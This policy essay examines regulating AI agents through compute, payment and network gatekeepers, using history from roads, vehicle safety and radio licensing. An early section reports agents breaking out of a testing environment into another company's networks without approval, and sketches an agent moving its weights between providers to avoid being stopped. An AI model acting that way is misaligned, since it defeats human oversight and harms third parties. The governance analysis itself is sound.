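# Regulating the infrastructure a technology depends on, and what past cases suggest for AI agents

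## Two ways to regulate a technology

Governments can regulate a technology directly, with rules for the thing itself or for the people who make it, or they can regulate the shared systems it needs in order to work. For example, they require manufacturers to fit seat belts in every new car, and they require drivers to have a licence to use public roads. The licence rule doesn't affect how cars are built. It works because a car is of little use without a road, and because the state controls who may drive there.

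The seat-belt rule is direct regulation. The road is complementary infrastructure, meaning a shared system that other people build and run and that a technology needs to be useful. Many other technologies depend on such systems. Small generators need the electricity grid, radio transmitters need a share of the airwaves, and online shops need a way to take payment. A government that dislikes how people use one of these technologies can regulate the technology itself or the infrastructure it depends on.

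The same choice has come up for AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out actions, such as browsing, buying or running code, with little supervision. Several governments have begun to write laws for the companies that develop AI models. But agents act through systems that belong to others, and it is an open question whether rules on those systems would give more leverage over agents than rules on the models. Leverage here means how much harmful use a rule prevents relative to the lawful use it blocks or burdens.

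### What an AI agent needs

An AI agent runs on a model, which is a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Each step the agent takes requires arithmetic on those numbers, done on specialised chips that use a lot of electricity. Most people who use agents don't own such chips, so they rent time on them from a cloud provider or pay an AI company to run the model. The agent also needs network access to reach websites and other software, and it needs accounts because many sites let only logged-in users do anything important.

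An AI agent also needs money to buy things. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026), the internet company Cloudflare announced wallets in August 2026 that would give agents spending controls and a balance in stablecoins, which are digital tokens whose value tracks an ordinary currency. At the time, customers could only claim a name for their wallet.

Each of these needs creates a possible control point, a place in the infrastructure where someone can observe access, attach conditions to it or refuse it. The firm or agency that runs a control point is its gatekeeper. For an agent, the gatekeepers include the electricity utility, the cloud provider, the bank and the website. Often the most useful thing a gatekeeper can find out is who the agent's principal is, meaning the person or organisation it acts for. Existing proposals for new shared systems to record this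 include one in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025). However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) rates such infrastructure as less mature for detecting and remedying harm.

An agent still has these needs when it is out of its developer's control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents exploited weaknesses in an internal testing environment, reached the open internet and got into the networks of another AI company, Hugging Face. No human knew of this or approved it. But the agents' weights ran on OpenAI's own machines throughout, so OpenAI could in principle have stopped the agents by switching those machines off.

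The essay *On the Loose* also outlines a harder case, from work by Song and co-authors, in which an agent pays for its own computing and can move its weights from one infrastructure provider to another. Such an agent would still need providers, but no single one could stop it.

### Limiting the amount or limiting the conduct

Infrastructure rules come in two sorts, and much of the debate about them goes wrong when people confuse the two. A capacity control limits how much of a technology people can use, whether the uses are good or bad. For example, a city might admit only 10,000 cars a day. A conduct control makes access depend on how people use the technology, or on who is responsible for it. For example, a city might take licences away from drunk drivers.

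Proposals for governing "compute", the computing power behind AI, include both approaches. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests caps on the amount of computation, which the hardware itself could enforce by shutting down any large cluster that exceeded a threshold. It also suggests know-your-customer rules, which require providers of computing power to verify who their customers are before serving them. These rules are a fairly mild control on conduct, since a provider can comply without looking at what its customers do, and their main effect is to make someone answerable afterwards.

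A capacity control is simple to run because the gatekeeper only has to measure usage, without making any judgement about it. But the limit applies equally to a hospital and a fraudster, and it doesn't stop harmful uses that need little capacity. This matters for agents because one agent sending fraudulent emails uses very little computing power.

A conduct control can target the fraudster, but only if the gatekeeper learns something about its customers, which costs money and reduces their privacy. The loss of privacy grows as the control gets closer to actual use. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models while people are using them, notes that monitoring individual queries directly affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a developer's training run does not. Training is the one-off process that produces a model, and a provider reporting a training run handles few people's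 private information.

### When to make a third party responsible

A simpler approach is to leave the infrastructure alone and punish whoever does harm. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* makes a version of this case, arguing that effective regulation has dealt with a technology's effects rather than the technology itself. In its examples, governments regulated railway rates and the safety of railway workers, not the tracks and switches, and they regulated whether access to telegraph wires was just and reasonable.

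The telegraph rule regulates infrastructure by requiring the operator to serve people on fair terms, whereas a rule that makes the operator a gatekeeper requires it to keep some people out. An operator under both duties has to know which customers it may lawfully refuse, and that is often the hard part of complying.

Punishing harmful effects also presupposes that the authorities can find the person responsible, and that the penalty will matter to them. Reinier Kraakman, a legal scholar, took up the cases where this fails. In *Gatekeepers* (1986) Kraakman considered when the law should impose liability on people who neither commit the misconduct nor chiefly profit from it, but who could prevent it. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are one example. Another, at the time only a legislative proposal, was the employer who hires immigrants without the right to work. Kraakman set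 four conditions, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, reproduces. In plainer words, gatekeeper liability makes sense where:

1. the misconduct is serious, and penalties that are practical to impose do not deter it;
2. gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it;
3. gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them;
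4. legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Of these conditions, AI agents seem most likely to meet the one about deterrence. Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the standard remedies for an untrustworthy human agent (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) might not be effective for AI agents, which make decisions nobody can interpret and operate at unprecedented speed and scale. Deterrence is even harder when the principal hides behind a false name or lives in a country that will not cooperate.

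Gatekeepers' private incentives to prevent harm vary a lot. A bank that has to refund its customers after a fraud already looks for fraud, so a legal duty to do so adds little, but a cloud provider that charges by the hour loses nothing when a customer's agent defrauds a stranger.

Most schemes are weakest on reliability. Even if a gatekeeper can identify a wrongdoer and refuse to supply them, the refusal fails if another supplier will serve them.

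The cost of regulating through a gatekeeper depends largely on the role the law gives it. Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who alert the authorities to misconduct, from bouncers, who turn people away on some simple ground, and chaperones, who know a client well enough to monitor and influence what the client does. Lawyers and accountants can act as chaperones because they have long relationships with their clients and know the rules that apply to them. Zittrain doubted that the operators of early online message boards could do the same, since they would have had to judge whether each posting was true. A cloud provider with many customers is in much the same position. It can check names against a list with little trouble, as a bouncer would, but it cannot easily tell whether an agent that fills in 4,000 web forms overnight is conducting research or committing fraud.

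Lawyers who have studied gatekeepers in finance are wary of regulating through them. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, lists familiar defects. Gatekeepers may care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongdoing, they depend financially on the clients they are meant to monitor, and when several work on the same transaction, their duties overlap and leave gaps. Tuch argues that the law should add gatekeeper liability to the wrongdoers' own liability only where the combination deters misconduct at lower cost than the alternatives, and that showing this is "difficult if not impossible".

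Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels proposed a reporting duty for gatekeepers based on the rules against money laundering. Gatekeepers would have to report suspicions about clients to a regulator, and in return would gain immunity from later lawsuits. If courts read that immunity narrowly, a gatekeeper who reports has admitted to seeing warning signs, and may end up more exposed to liability than one who noticed nothing. If courts read it broadly, a gatekeeper can file a report and stop looking. Tuch examines the proposal and supports it despite this dilemma. Anyone drafting a duty for cloud providers to report suspicious agents would face the same problem, and would have to decide early what a provider gets for reporting.

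Requiring large firms to police other firms also raises a political worry. *The New Gatekeepers*, a law article on the practice, says it gives promising tools to regulators who are short of resources, but warns that a badly designed scheme creates unaccountable authority. A government department that refuses someone a licence usually has to give reasons and allow an appeal, while a payment company that closes an account may have to do neither.

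Some rules change how a system works instead of relying on a gatekeeper's judgement. A speed bump, for example, slows drivers with no police officer present. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig popularised this idea for the internet with the phrase "code is law", though Lessig credited the original idea to Joel Reidenberg. Software determines what people can do online, so a government that can get the software changed can change behaviour. Hardware that shuts itself down above a computing threshold is a proposal of this type. Lessig worried that overeager regulators would use rules of this kind in ways that disrupt legitimate uses and intrude on the freedom of those who make technology. Zittrain combined Lessig's idea with Kraakman's, and treated enlisting intermediaries and redesigning technology as the two main responses when regulating individuals directly does not work.

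### What makes a good control point

Kraakman's conditions concern the gatekeeper, but what the gatekeeper controls also matters. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of this for AI in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, where they name four properties that make computing power a promising place to intervene.

Large-scale AI is detectable because it runs on thousands of chips in big buildings that use a great deal of power. For example, a cluster of 20,000 high-end Nvidia chips contains 2,500 eight-chip systems. Each system draws 10.2 kilowatts, so together they draw over 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

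Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them, if necessary by unplugging them. Published ideas are harder to control. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Computing power can be quantified because chips are easy to count and have measurable speeds, and cloud providers already track usage for billing.

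The supply chain for AI chips is concentrated. In 2024, one company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced ones, using machines that only ASML produced.

Sastry and colleagues rated the other ingredients of AI on the same four properties, and rated the finished model too:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | High | High | High | High |
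| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the four properties are useful well beyond chips. Cash, for example, rates poorly on them, and bank transfers rate fairly well.

The top row of the table describes the training of large models far better than their use, and running agents is a form of use. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that a single copy of a model can run on relatively little computing power, which makes it extremely difficult to find the computer it is running on, and that copies spread easily through publication or theft. They concluded that rules on the use of AI would not suffice against the most severe risks, and that governments therefore needed rules on development as well. Computing power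 still helps to show who can run models on the largest scale, so this sort of control could plausibly reach a company with 100,000 agents, but mostly not a person with one agent on a home computer.

### Displacement and over-blocking

Zittrain's history includes an example of a control point that vanished. The company Grokster distributed software for swapping files, many of them unauthorised copies of music. It closed after the US Supreme Court ruled against it in 2005. The software did not depend on a central service, so it kept working for everyone who already had it, and nearly identical programs were available elsewhere. Zittrain judged the effect on copyright infringement "negligible".

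Displacement is the movement of blocked users to another provider, country or technology. For AI agents, the most likely route is open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them. *Beyond Training* cites Alexander's argument that highly capable open-weight models make control through computing providers partly obsolete, because people can deploy them without going through a handful of cloud companies. "Partly" seems right, because the hardware for the strongest models is still expensive, and an agent running on private hardware must still get past websites and payment systems to do much.

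Over-blocking is a gatekeeper's refusal to serve lawful users in order to avoid risk, and the harm can begin before anyone is refused. Zittrain worried that if courts stretched the Grokster ruling too far, people who wanted to obey the law but could not afford a lawsuit would give up, while big software companies could afford lawyers and anonymous hobbyists could ignore the law. The example was LOCKSS, a file-sharing system that libraries use to preserve documents by keeping many copies of them. Its designers and cautious academic sponsors would not want to risk being accused of helping pirates.

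Laidlaw (2010), in *A Framework for Identifying Internet Information Gatekeepers*, argues that the neglect of people whose access gatekeepers control stems from gatekeeper theory. Traditional writing on the subject treated these people as possible sources of misconduct and paid little attention to their rights.

### A rough measure of leverage

A small calculation helps to show how these considerations trade off. For an infrastructure rule:

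harm prevented = share of harmful uses that need the infrastructure × share of those the gatekeeper catches × (1 − share of those caught that are displaced)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of harmful uses need the infrastructure, that the gatekeeper blocks 60% of those, and that half of the blocked uses happen anyway by another route. Out of 100 harmful uses, 90 need the infrastructure and the gatekeeper blocks 54. Of those 54, 27 still happen, so the rule prevents 27% of harmful uses. If only a tenth of the blocked uses found another route, the rule would prevent about 49%.

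By comparison, a direct rule, such as a safety duty on developers, might cover 70% of harmful uses and halve the harm from those, preventing 35% of the total harm. The infrastructure rule prevents 54% × (1 − displacement), which is greater than 35% only while displacement stays below about 35%. In this example, the better choice therefore depends almost entirely on how easily users who are blocked can go elsewhere, which regulators seldom know in advance.

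The share of harmful uses that need the infrastructure matters nearly as much. If open-weight models on private machines lowered that share from 90% to 60%, the infrastructure rule could prevent at most 36% of harmful uses, and it would prevent fewer than the direct rule once 3% of blocked users got around it.

A government can have both rules. If they work independently, an infrastructure rule that prevents 27% of harmful uses leaves 73 out of 100, and a direct rule that prevents 35% of those brings the total prevented to about 53%. In practice the rules would probably overlap, since both catch careless people more easily than determined ones. The formula also treats all harmful uses as equally bad, so it overstates the benefit of infrastructure rules if the people who move elsewhere are also the most dangerous.

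The formula leaves out over-blocking, which needs its own count. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, of whom 100 intend harm, and it catches 60 of them but wrongly refuses 1% of everyone else. It then refuses 999 lawful customers, or about 17 for each wrongdoer caught. If half of those caught go elsewhere, that rises to about 33 for each harmful use prevented. People might accept that ratio to stop an attack on a hospital but not to stop spam, and a single score combining prevented harms with wrongful refusals would hide that choice.

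The gatekeeper has no reason to weigh the harm of serving a wrongdoer against the harm of refusing an innocent customer as the public would. If it earns $100 from a customer and faces a $50,000 penalty for serving a wrongdoer, it does best to refuse anyone with more than a 1 in 500 chance of being one. Among customers just above that cutoff, it turns away about 499 innocent people for every wrongdoer.

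## Roads and the motor car

Britain had laws for motor vehicles well before it had motor cars. Around 1860 most of the steam vehicles on its roads were farm engines, which hauled wagons or travelled slowly between farms to plough. The Locomotive Act 1861 limited them to 10 miles an hour in the country and 5 in towns, but it also recognised them in law and kept their tolls no higher than those for horse-drawn traffic. Nicholson (1982) writes in *The Losing Battle, 1861–81* that the immediate result was faster growth in their numbers.

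Four years later, the Locomotives Act 1865 cut the speed limits to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. It required a crew of three for every engine, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag to warn riders and help horses past.

These were formally rules about using roads, but they worked as direct regulation of the machine, and a driver couldn't earn an exemption by being careful or accepting liability for any damage. Petrol cars fell under the same rules when they began to arrive from France and Germany in the early 1890s, because the courts had read "locomotive" to cover any vehicle not moved by a horse or a man's legs. In January 1896 Walter Arnold received what was apparently the first speeding ticket in British history, according to Snopes' *Walter Arnold, January 1896*.

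Parliament dropped the 1865 law's red flag requirement in 1878, before the first petrol car reached Britain, but people often get the date wrong. *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, uses the 1865 law as a warning against hasty AI rules and dates its repeal to 1896. After 1878 someone still had to walk 20 yards ahead, and a few counties brought the flag back through local byelaws. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014) corrects the belief that the London-to-Brighton run of November 1896 celebrated the end of the flag. The run marked the start of UK Parliament's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896*, which freed vehicles under three tons from the old restrictions if they gave off no visible smoke. The Act allowed a maximum speed of 14 miles an hour, and the government department in charge set the actual limit at 12.

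Historians disagree about how much damage the old laws did. *The growth of motor traffic*, in Traffic in Towns, dates the first motor vehicle on British roads to 1888, holds that the Acts kept cars from becoming established "for a few years", and counts nearly 400,000 vehicles by 1914. Some accounts date the birth of the British industry to 1896, when the law changed. Others think the law mattered little, and blame cheap coal, good steam engines and engineering firms that cared more about craftsmanship than about production methods or the market. The delay was probably real but short, since the old laws did not deter the investors who registered the first British manufacturing group in November 1895.

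The AEI essay also argues that the flag guarded against a danger more typical of horses, which can bolt, and that people who had only seen slow engines did not learn to get out of the way of fast ones. The first point is fair, though steam engines did frighten horses. The essay uses the second point to blame the laws for additional injuries after their repeal, but it gives no figures.

### Plates and licences

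The UK's *Motor Car Act 1903* required owners to register every car with a county or borough council, for 20 shillings, and to display the number the council assigned. It also required every driver on a public highway to hold a licence, and it made reckless or dangerous driving an offence, judged by the state of the road and the traffic on it. Registration and licensing let the authorities identify motorists, and in exchange Parliament raised the speed limit to 20 miles an hour.

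A council had to grant a licence, without any test of skill, to any resident aged 17 or over who paid five shillings, unless that person was disqualified or already held one. Motorcyclists could get one at 14. The licence mattered because a court could take it away. After a conviction for a driving offence, other than a first or second offence of simple speeding, a court could suspend the licence and bar the driver from getting another. It also had to write the conviction on the licence and notify the council.

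This division of labour dealt with over-blocking. The council, which controlled admission, could not turn people away because it thought them risky. Courts decided whom to exclude after a conviction, and a disqualified driver could appeal.

Number plates work because everyone can see a car's mark, but only the council that issued it holds the register linking it to the owner's name and address. The mark shows a number and the issuing council, so a pedestrian knocked down by a car needs only to remember it for the council to look up the owner. If the driver had refused to give a name, the 1903 Act obliged the owner to supply any information that might identify the driver.

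Public access to car owners' names was contentious from the start. UK Parliament's *County Council Register of Motor Cars* (1906) records an exchange in which a member asked the government to open the registers to the public for a small fee. The minister, John Burns, replied that anyone who showed "reasonable cause" could already buy a copy of an entry for a shilling. He said open registers might expose owners to advertising touts, annoyance and even intimidation, but admitted that the police sometimes had considerable difficulty in getting owners' names. The system therefore protected owners' privacy partly through the "reasonable cause" rule and partly because it was clumsy.

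The number-plate system's weak points lasted for decades. Parliament expected some abuses, and the 1903 Act made it an offence to forge a plate, lend one fraudulently or let one become hard to read. A subtler problem was that the register could go out of date. Commercial Motor's *Registration and Licensing* described police in 1969 tracing a hit-and-run car to its registered owner, who had sold it weeks earlier and told nobody. A plate also identifies only the car, so somebody still has to establish who was driving. Designers of identifiers for AI agents, discussed in a later section, must also decide who may look up a name and who keeps the register current.

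### The American laws of 1966

For decades, American car regulation was mostly of this kind, and the states ran it. Pressure for rules on the vehicles themselves grew after the campaigner Ralph Nader attacked the industry's designs in the mid-1960s. The Long and Short's *What Ralph Nader taught us about car safety* reports that a Senate committee echoed many of Nader's findings and condemned the industry's "chronic subordination of safe design to promotional styling".

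In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set minimum safety standards for new vehicles, and the Highway Safety Act, which required each state to run a safety programme that met federal standards on matters such as driver licensing, vehicle registration and road design. The first vehicle standards took effect on 1 January 1968. States that didn't run such a programme could lose some highway money.

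The vehicle law was much easier to administer than the highway law. A regulator could deal with a small number of manufacturers and make each car safer once, at the factory. The highway law had to work through 50 state governments, which then had to influence millions of drivers every day.

### How many lives the vehicle rules saved

The best-known estimate is that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. It comes from *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* by Charles Kahane, who worked for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency that writes the vehicle standards.

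For each technology, NHTSA used crash data to compare deaths in vehicles built just before and just after a model received it, with statistical controls for other differences. Kahane then used the results to estimate how many people would have died without the technologies. Suppose 381 belted drivers died in head-on crashes in cars with air bags. Earlier evaluations had found that air bags cut such deaths by 25.3%, so without them there would have been about 510 deaths. Removing seat belts as well, which cut the risk by 42%, raises the estimate to 879. Also removing steering columns that absorb energy, which cut it by 12.1%, raises it to 1,000. The three technologies therefore saved an estimated 619 lives in this example. Kahane called the inference a "leap of faith", since nobody can identify the people who were saved.

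Comparing cars from adjacent years is a good way to separate the effect of a device from the effects of the road and the driver, but it does not separate regulation from voluntary improvement. The estimate of 613,501 lives saved includes those saved by equipment that manufacturers installed before a standard required it, and by some improvements that no standard ever required. The number due to regulation is therefore smaller by an unknown amount.

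Seat belts account for 329,715 of the lives saved, more than half, and they show how far a vehicle rule can depend on a rule for drivers. Progress slowed between 1978 and 1982 because fewer people were wearing the belts their cars already had. The states then passed laws requiring people to wear them, and the estimated number of lives saved per year rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988. That gain, the largest in the whole period, came from police enforcing a conduct rule on public roads. NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2015 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2016) estimates that belts saved 13,941 people in 2015 and would have saved another 2,804 if everyone in a fatal crash had worn one.

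Kahane's figures also leave much of the fall in road death rates unexplained by vehicle technology. The full-length version of the study, Kahane (2015), reports that deaths per mile travelled fell by 81%, from 28,183 deaths in 662 billion miles in 1960 to 21,696 in 2,653 billion miles in 2012. The model estimates that without the vehicle technologies the rate would still have fallen by more than half, from about 43 deaths per billion miles to about 19. It leaves out road engineering, campaigns against drunk driving, changes in the mix of vehicles and better emergency medicine, so it can't be used to estimate how much each contributed. Safety+Health's report on the study lists safer roads among NHTSA's four key factors.

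### Whether better roads save lives

Noland (2003), in *Traffic Fatalities and Injuries*, used data on US states over time to test whether better roads explained much of the remaining fall in deaths, and did not find the safety gain that engineers would have expected. The study looked at total lane miles, the share of each type of road, and the average number and width of lanes, and controlled for population, age, income, alcohol consumption, seat-belt laws and use, and a stand-in for medical progress. Belt use, an ageing population, less drinking and better medicine explained much of the fall in deaths.

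One plausible reason is that drivers go faster on wider, straighter roads. But a state-level study doesn't measure individual roads. A state may widen its roads because traffic there is growing or already dangerous, which would make the widening look useless or harmful. Findings about lane width also don't apply to barriers, lighting or junction design.

From the late 1990s, Sweden converted many of its wide two-lane roads to three lanes. The middle lane alternates between directions, and a steel cable barrier separates opposing traffic. VTI, the Swedish road research institute, found that deaths on these roads fell by roughly three-quarters. A driver who falls asleep hits the cable instead of an oncoming lorry, so the barrier works even if nobody drives more carefully.

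The National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, warn that many before-and-after studies of road safety measures exaggerate the benefits, because road agencies tend to fix sites that have just had an unusually bad run. Suppose a junction that averages six crashes a year has ten one year. The council installs a signal, and the next year there are six. The signal seems to have cut crashes by 40%, but it may have had no effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

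The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) describes a standard correction, the empirical Bayes method. It predicts how many crashes a site would have had without the work by combining the site's own history with the record of similar untreated sites. If the similar sites averaged six crashes, and that average had the same weight as the junction's own count, the method would predict eight crashes at the junction, and the estimated benefit would fall from 40% to 25%. In practice, the weights depend on how reliable each figure is.

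Regression to the mean probably can't explain a fall of three-quarters across long stretches of road. The Swedish and American findings are compatible if the effect depends on the kind of improvement. More and wider lanes give drivers room to take more risk, while a barrier prevents one kind of fatal crash however people drive.

### Tying highway money to state laws

American states license drivers and write traffic laws, so Congress has often used money to influence the states. Under conditional funding, a state that declines to pass a particular law loses part of its federal highway grant. Road funding thus lets the federal government set conditions for the states, which in turn set conditions for drivers.

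Congress used federal highway funding in 1974 to get a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, mainly to save fuel during the oil crisis. Deaths of people in cars and light trucks fell about 20%, from 38,739 in 1973 to 31,145 in 1974. In Kahane's model, vehicle safety technology saved slightly fewer lives in 1974 than in 1973, which rules out better vehicles as the cause. But the limit coincided with high fuel prices and an economic slowdown, which changed how much people drove and when, so the national totals don't isolate the limit's effect.

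Motorcycle helmet laws show the effect of federal money more clearly. Under the Highway Safety Act, the federal government used a financial penalty to press states to require helmets, and by 1975 nearly all of them did. Congress removed the penalty in 1976, and within a few years about half the states had repealed or weakened their laws. Evidently many legislatures had required helmets only to avoid the penalty.

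The leading court case on conditions attached to federal grants concerned the drinking age. Some states let people buy alcohol at 18 or 19, so teenagers in stricter states drove across the border to drink, and some crashed on the way home. In 1984 Congress told states to raise the age to 21 or lose a share of their highway money. South Dakota, which sold weak beer to 19-year-olds, sued. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Supreme Court sided with Congress. It held that conditions on grants must serve the general welfare, be clear, relate to the purpose of the spending, break no other part of the Constitution and not amount to compulsion. South Dakota stood to lose only 5% of certain grants, which the Court regarded as mild encouragement. In 2012 the Court found a threat to states' entire Medicaid funding coercive, so the size of the sum matters.

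Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented on grounds that apply to many infrastructure rules. She argued that the drinking age stopped teenagers from drinking even when they had no plans to drive, and did nothing about the adults who caused most drunk driving.

Reviews of before-and-after studies generally find fewer crashes among young people after states raised the drinking age, by about 16% in the typical study. In 2009, Jeffrey Miron and Elina Tetelbaum compared states that raised the age before Congress acted with states that did so under federal pressure. They found that the early adopters accounted for the national effect, and that even in those states it faded soon after the first year. States that chose the law may have enforced it harder, or may also have been tackling drunk driving in other ways, and comparing adoption dates can't separate these explanations. Either way, federal money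 could get states to pass the law more reliably than it could get them to enforce it.

### From rules to recalls

Direct regulation also had problems. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), the lawyers Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst studied NHTSA's early decades and asked why an agency that Congress created to force better design spent so much of its effort on recalls, which fix cars already sold.

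When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wrote a forward-looking standard, manufacturers challenged it in court, and judges demanded detailed proof that the standard was practicable and its tests were objective. In 1972, for example, a federal appeals court sent back a rule on automatic crash protection because it specified the test dummy too loosely. Congress also intervened in 1974, banning a requirement that cars not start until the driver buckled up, because it had annoyed the public so much.

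Recalls were far easier to defend. The agency had to show that a particular car had a defect, and courts readily accepted that whoever sold a faulty product should repair it. Mashaw and Harfst thought this was a poor trade for safety, since defects cause only a small share of crashes and a recall does not improve cars without defects. Recalls also depend on the infrastructure. Manufacturers use the states' registration records to find the owners of affected cars, so those records now support the rules for vehicles too.

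### Which problems each approach solved

Vehicle standards worked best at reducing injuries during a crash. They required the cooperation of a few manufacturers and, apart from wearing seat belts, no action by drivers. Their main weakness was that they took a long time to reach most vehicles in use. By 2012 every new car and light truck in America had electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, but only about a fifth of the cars and light trucks on the road had it.

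A road rule can apply to every car, old or new, from the day it takes effect. Plates and licences let authorities find the person responsible, and gave courts a penalty that would matter to bad drivers, disqualification from driving. These measures gave regulators strong leverage, largely because motorists have no other road network to use. But public roads have no gates, so a disqualified driver can still drive and may not be caught.

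The two approaches can also substitute for each other. Kahane speculates that if seat belts and the other technologies had never existed, and deaths had kept climbing, the public might have demanded much stricter licensing and lower speed limits. Some of the 613,501 people would then have lived anyway, though Kahane thinks everyone's freedom to drive would have been restricted more.

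## Radio licences

Two nearby radio stations can't share a frequency, because a receiver tuned to it picks up both and the listener hears a jumble, so someone has to decide who may transmit, on which frequency and how powerfully. In most countries the government took that job, and the power to refuse a licence gave it influence over much more than interference.

### From interference to the public interest

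The first American radio law, passed in 1910, was direct regulation. It forbade steamers carrying 50 or more people to leave port without radio equipment and a skilled operator. The Radio Act of 1912 then required a government licence to transmit. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), interference rarely caused trouble at first, because there were more frequencies than stations.

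Broadcasting to the public took off in 1921. By November 1925 almost 600 stations were sharing 96 channels, and another 175 applicants were waiting. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, made room for stations by limiting their power and hours, but the Radio Act of 1912 did not authorise this. One court held that he could not refuse a licence to a qualified applicant just because the new station would interfere with others. In 1926 another held that a station could lawfully use a frequency he had not assigned to it. The Justice Department agreed in July, and Hoover gave up and asked stations to regulate themselves. Over about the next seven months, almost 200 new stations went on the air, on whatever frequencies they chose.

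Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which created the Federal Radio Commission and required it to grant or refuse licences according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Licences ran for limited periods and gave no ownership of the frequency, so every station had to apply regularly for renewal. In 1934 Congress transferred these powers to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which still has them.

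The Supreme Court justified the public-interest test by the scarcity of frequencies. The regulator had to choose among applicants, and when two were technically competent, it could only compare the service each would provide. In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase objected that land is scarce too, and that a government could prevent interference by selling rights to frequencies without judging the programmes. Coase was right that interference alone doesn't justify judging what stations broadcast. The United States has auctioned frequencies for mobile phones since the 1990s, but broadcasters still hold their licences on public-interest terms.

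### Reaching the networks through the stations

National networks such as NBC and CBS produced programmes and sent them to local stations over leased telephone lines. By the end of 1938, 341 of the country's 660 commercial stations were affiliated with a national network, and these affiliates had more than 97% of the night-time broadcasting power. The networks needed no licence to make programmes or sign contracts with stations, and the 1934 Act gave the FCC no express power over those contracts.

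The contracts typically barred a station from carrying any other network's programmes. In 1939 a smaller network, Mutual, had exclusive rights to baseball's World Series and offered the games to NBC and CBS stations in towns that had no other station. NBC and CBS invoked their contracts, and thousands of people could not hear the games.

The FCC first drafted a rule forbidding stations to sign such contracts. The final version, in 1941, said instead that the FCC would not license any station that had one. Other conditions limited affiliation contracts to two years and protected a station's right to turn down network programmes. NBC and CBS sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the rules. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that Congress had let the FCC choose among licence applicants but had not let it use that power to control the networks' business.

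The rules gave the FCC strong leverage because a network without stations has no listeners, and every station in the country needed an FCC licence, so NBC had nowhere else to take its programmes. The FCC also had some direct power over the networks, since NBC and CBS held licences for 18 stations between them, and it limited how many stations a network could own in one area.

### Brinkley and the Mexican border

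John R. Brinkley was a Kansas doctor who grew rich by transplanting goat glands into men who wanted to recover their virility. He also controlled KFKB, a radio station in Milford, Kansas. Three times a day he read out listeners' letters describing their symptoms, diagnosed them and prescribed numbered medicines. Druggists sold these and paid a fee on each sale. The D.C. Circuit's *KFKB Broadcasting Ass'n v. Federal Radio Commission* (1931) records that in one day's broadcasts Brinkley prescribed for 44 people and told 34 of them to buy his own medicines. Over three months, about 91% of the station's income came from the druggists and Brinkley's hospital.

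The 1927 Act did not allow the commission to censor programmes. But in June 1930 the commission refused to renew KFKB's licence, on the grounds that prescribing for unseen patients endangered public health and that the station served only Brinkley's interests. KFKB stayed on the air under a court order until the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal. The judges rejected the censorship claim because the commission had not inspected any broadcast in advance and had only considered the station's past conduct, as it was entitled to do at renewal.

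Brinkley got a licence from Mexico instead, and in 1931 opened a station at Villa Acuña, across the Rio Grande from Del Rio, Texas. The station eventually used several times the 50 kilowatts that American regulators normally allowed, so the refusal in Kansas gave him a larger audience in the end. Mexico had little reason to stop him, since the United States and Canada had divided most of the good frequencies between themselves.

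At first Brinkley could stay in the United States and send his talks to the transmitter by telephone line. Congress dealt with this in the Communications Act of 1934, which requires an FCC permit to supply programmes from an American studio to a foreign station that Americans can regularly hear. This covered only the part of the operation still on American soil, so Brinkley could cross the river to speak, and the station ran for several more years. Some American stations also kept carrying him. The trade magazine Broadcasting (1935) reported that an FCC commissioner had recommended refusing renewal to KFBI, in Abilene, Kansas, which had kept broadcasting talks by Brinkley and on his behalf.

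Mexico closed Brinkley's station only after signing a 1937 agreement with its neighbours on sharing frequencies. Direct law stopped Brinkley at about the same time, but it took a decade. Kansas revoked his medical licence in 1930. In 1939 he lost a libel suit against a medical editor who had called him a quack, and malpractice claims followed. By the time federal prosecutors charged him with mail fraud in 1941, he was bankrupt. The law on fraud and malpractice applied wherever the transmitter was, as long as Brinkley and his patients were in the United States.

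### Britain's offshore stations

In the early 1960s the BBC had a monopoly on radio broadcasting in Britain and played little pop music. From 1964 Radio Caroline and its imitators broadcast pop and advertisements from ships just outside British waters, and other stations broadcast from disused wartime forts. *Shutting down pop stations*, a blog post from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, says there were over a dozen ships and that their audiences far exceeded those of BBC programmes such as "Music While You Work".

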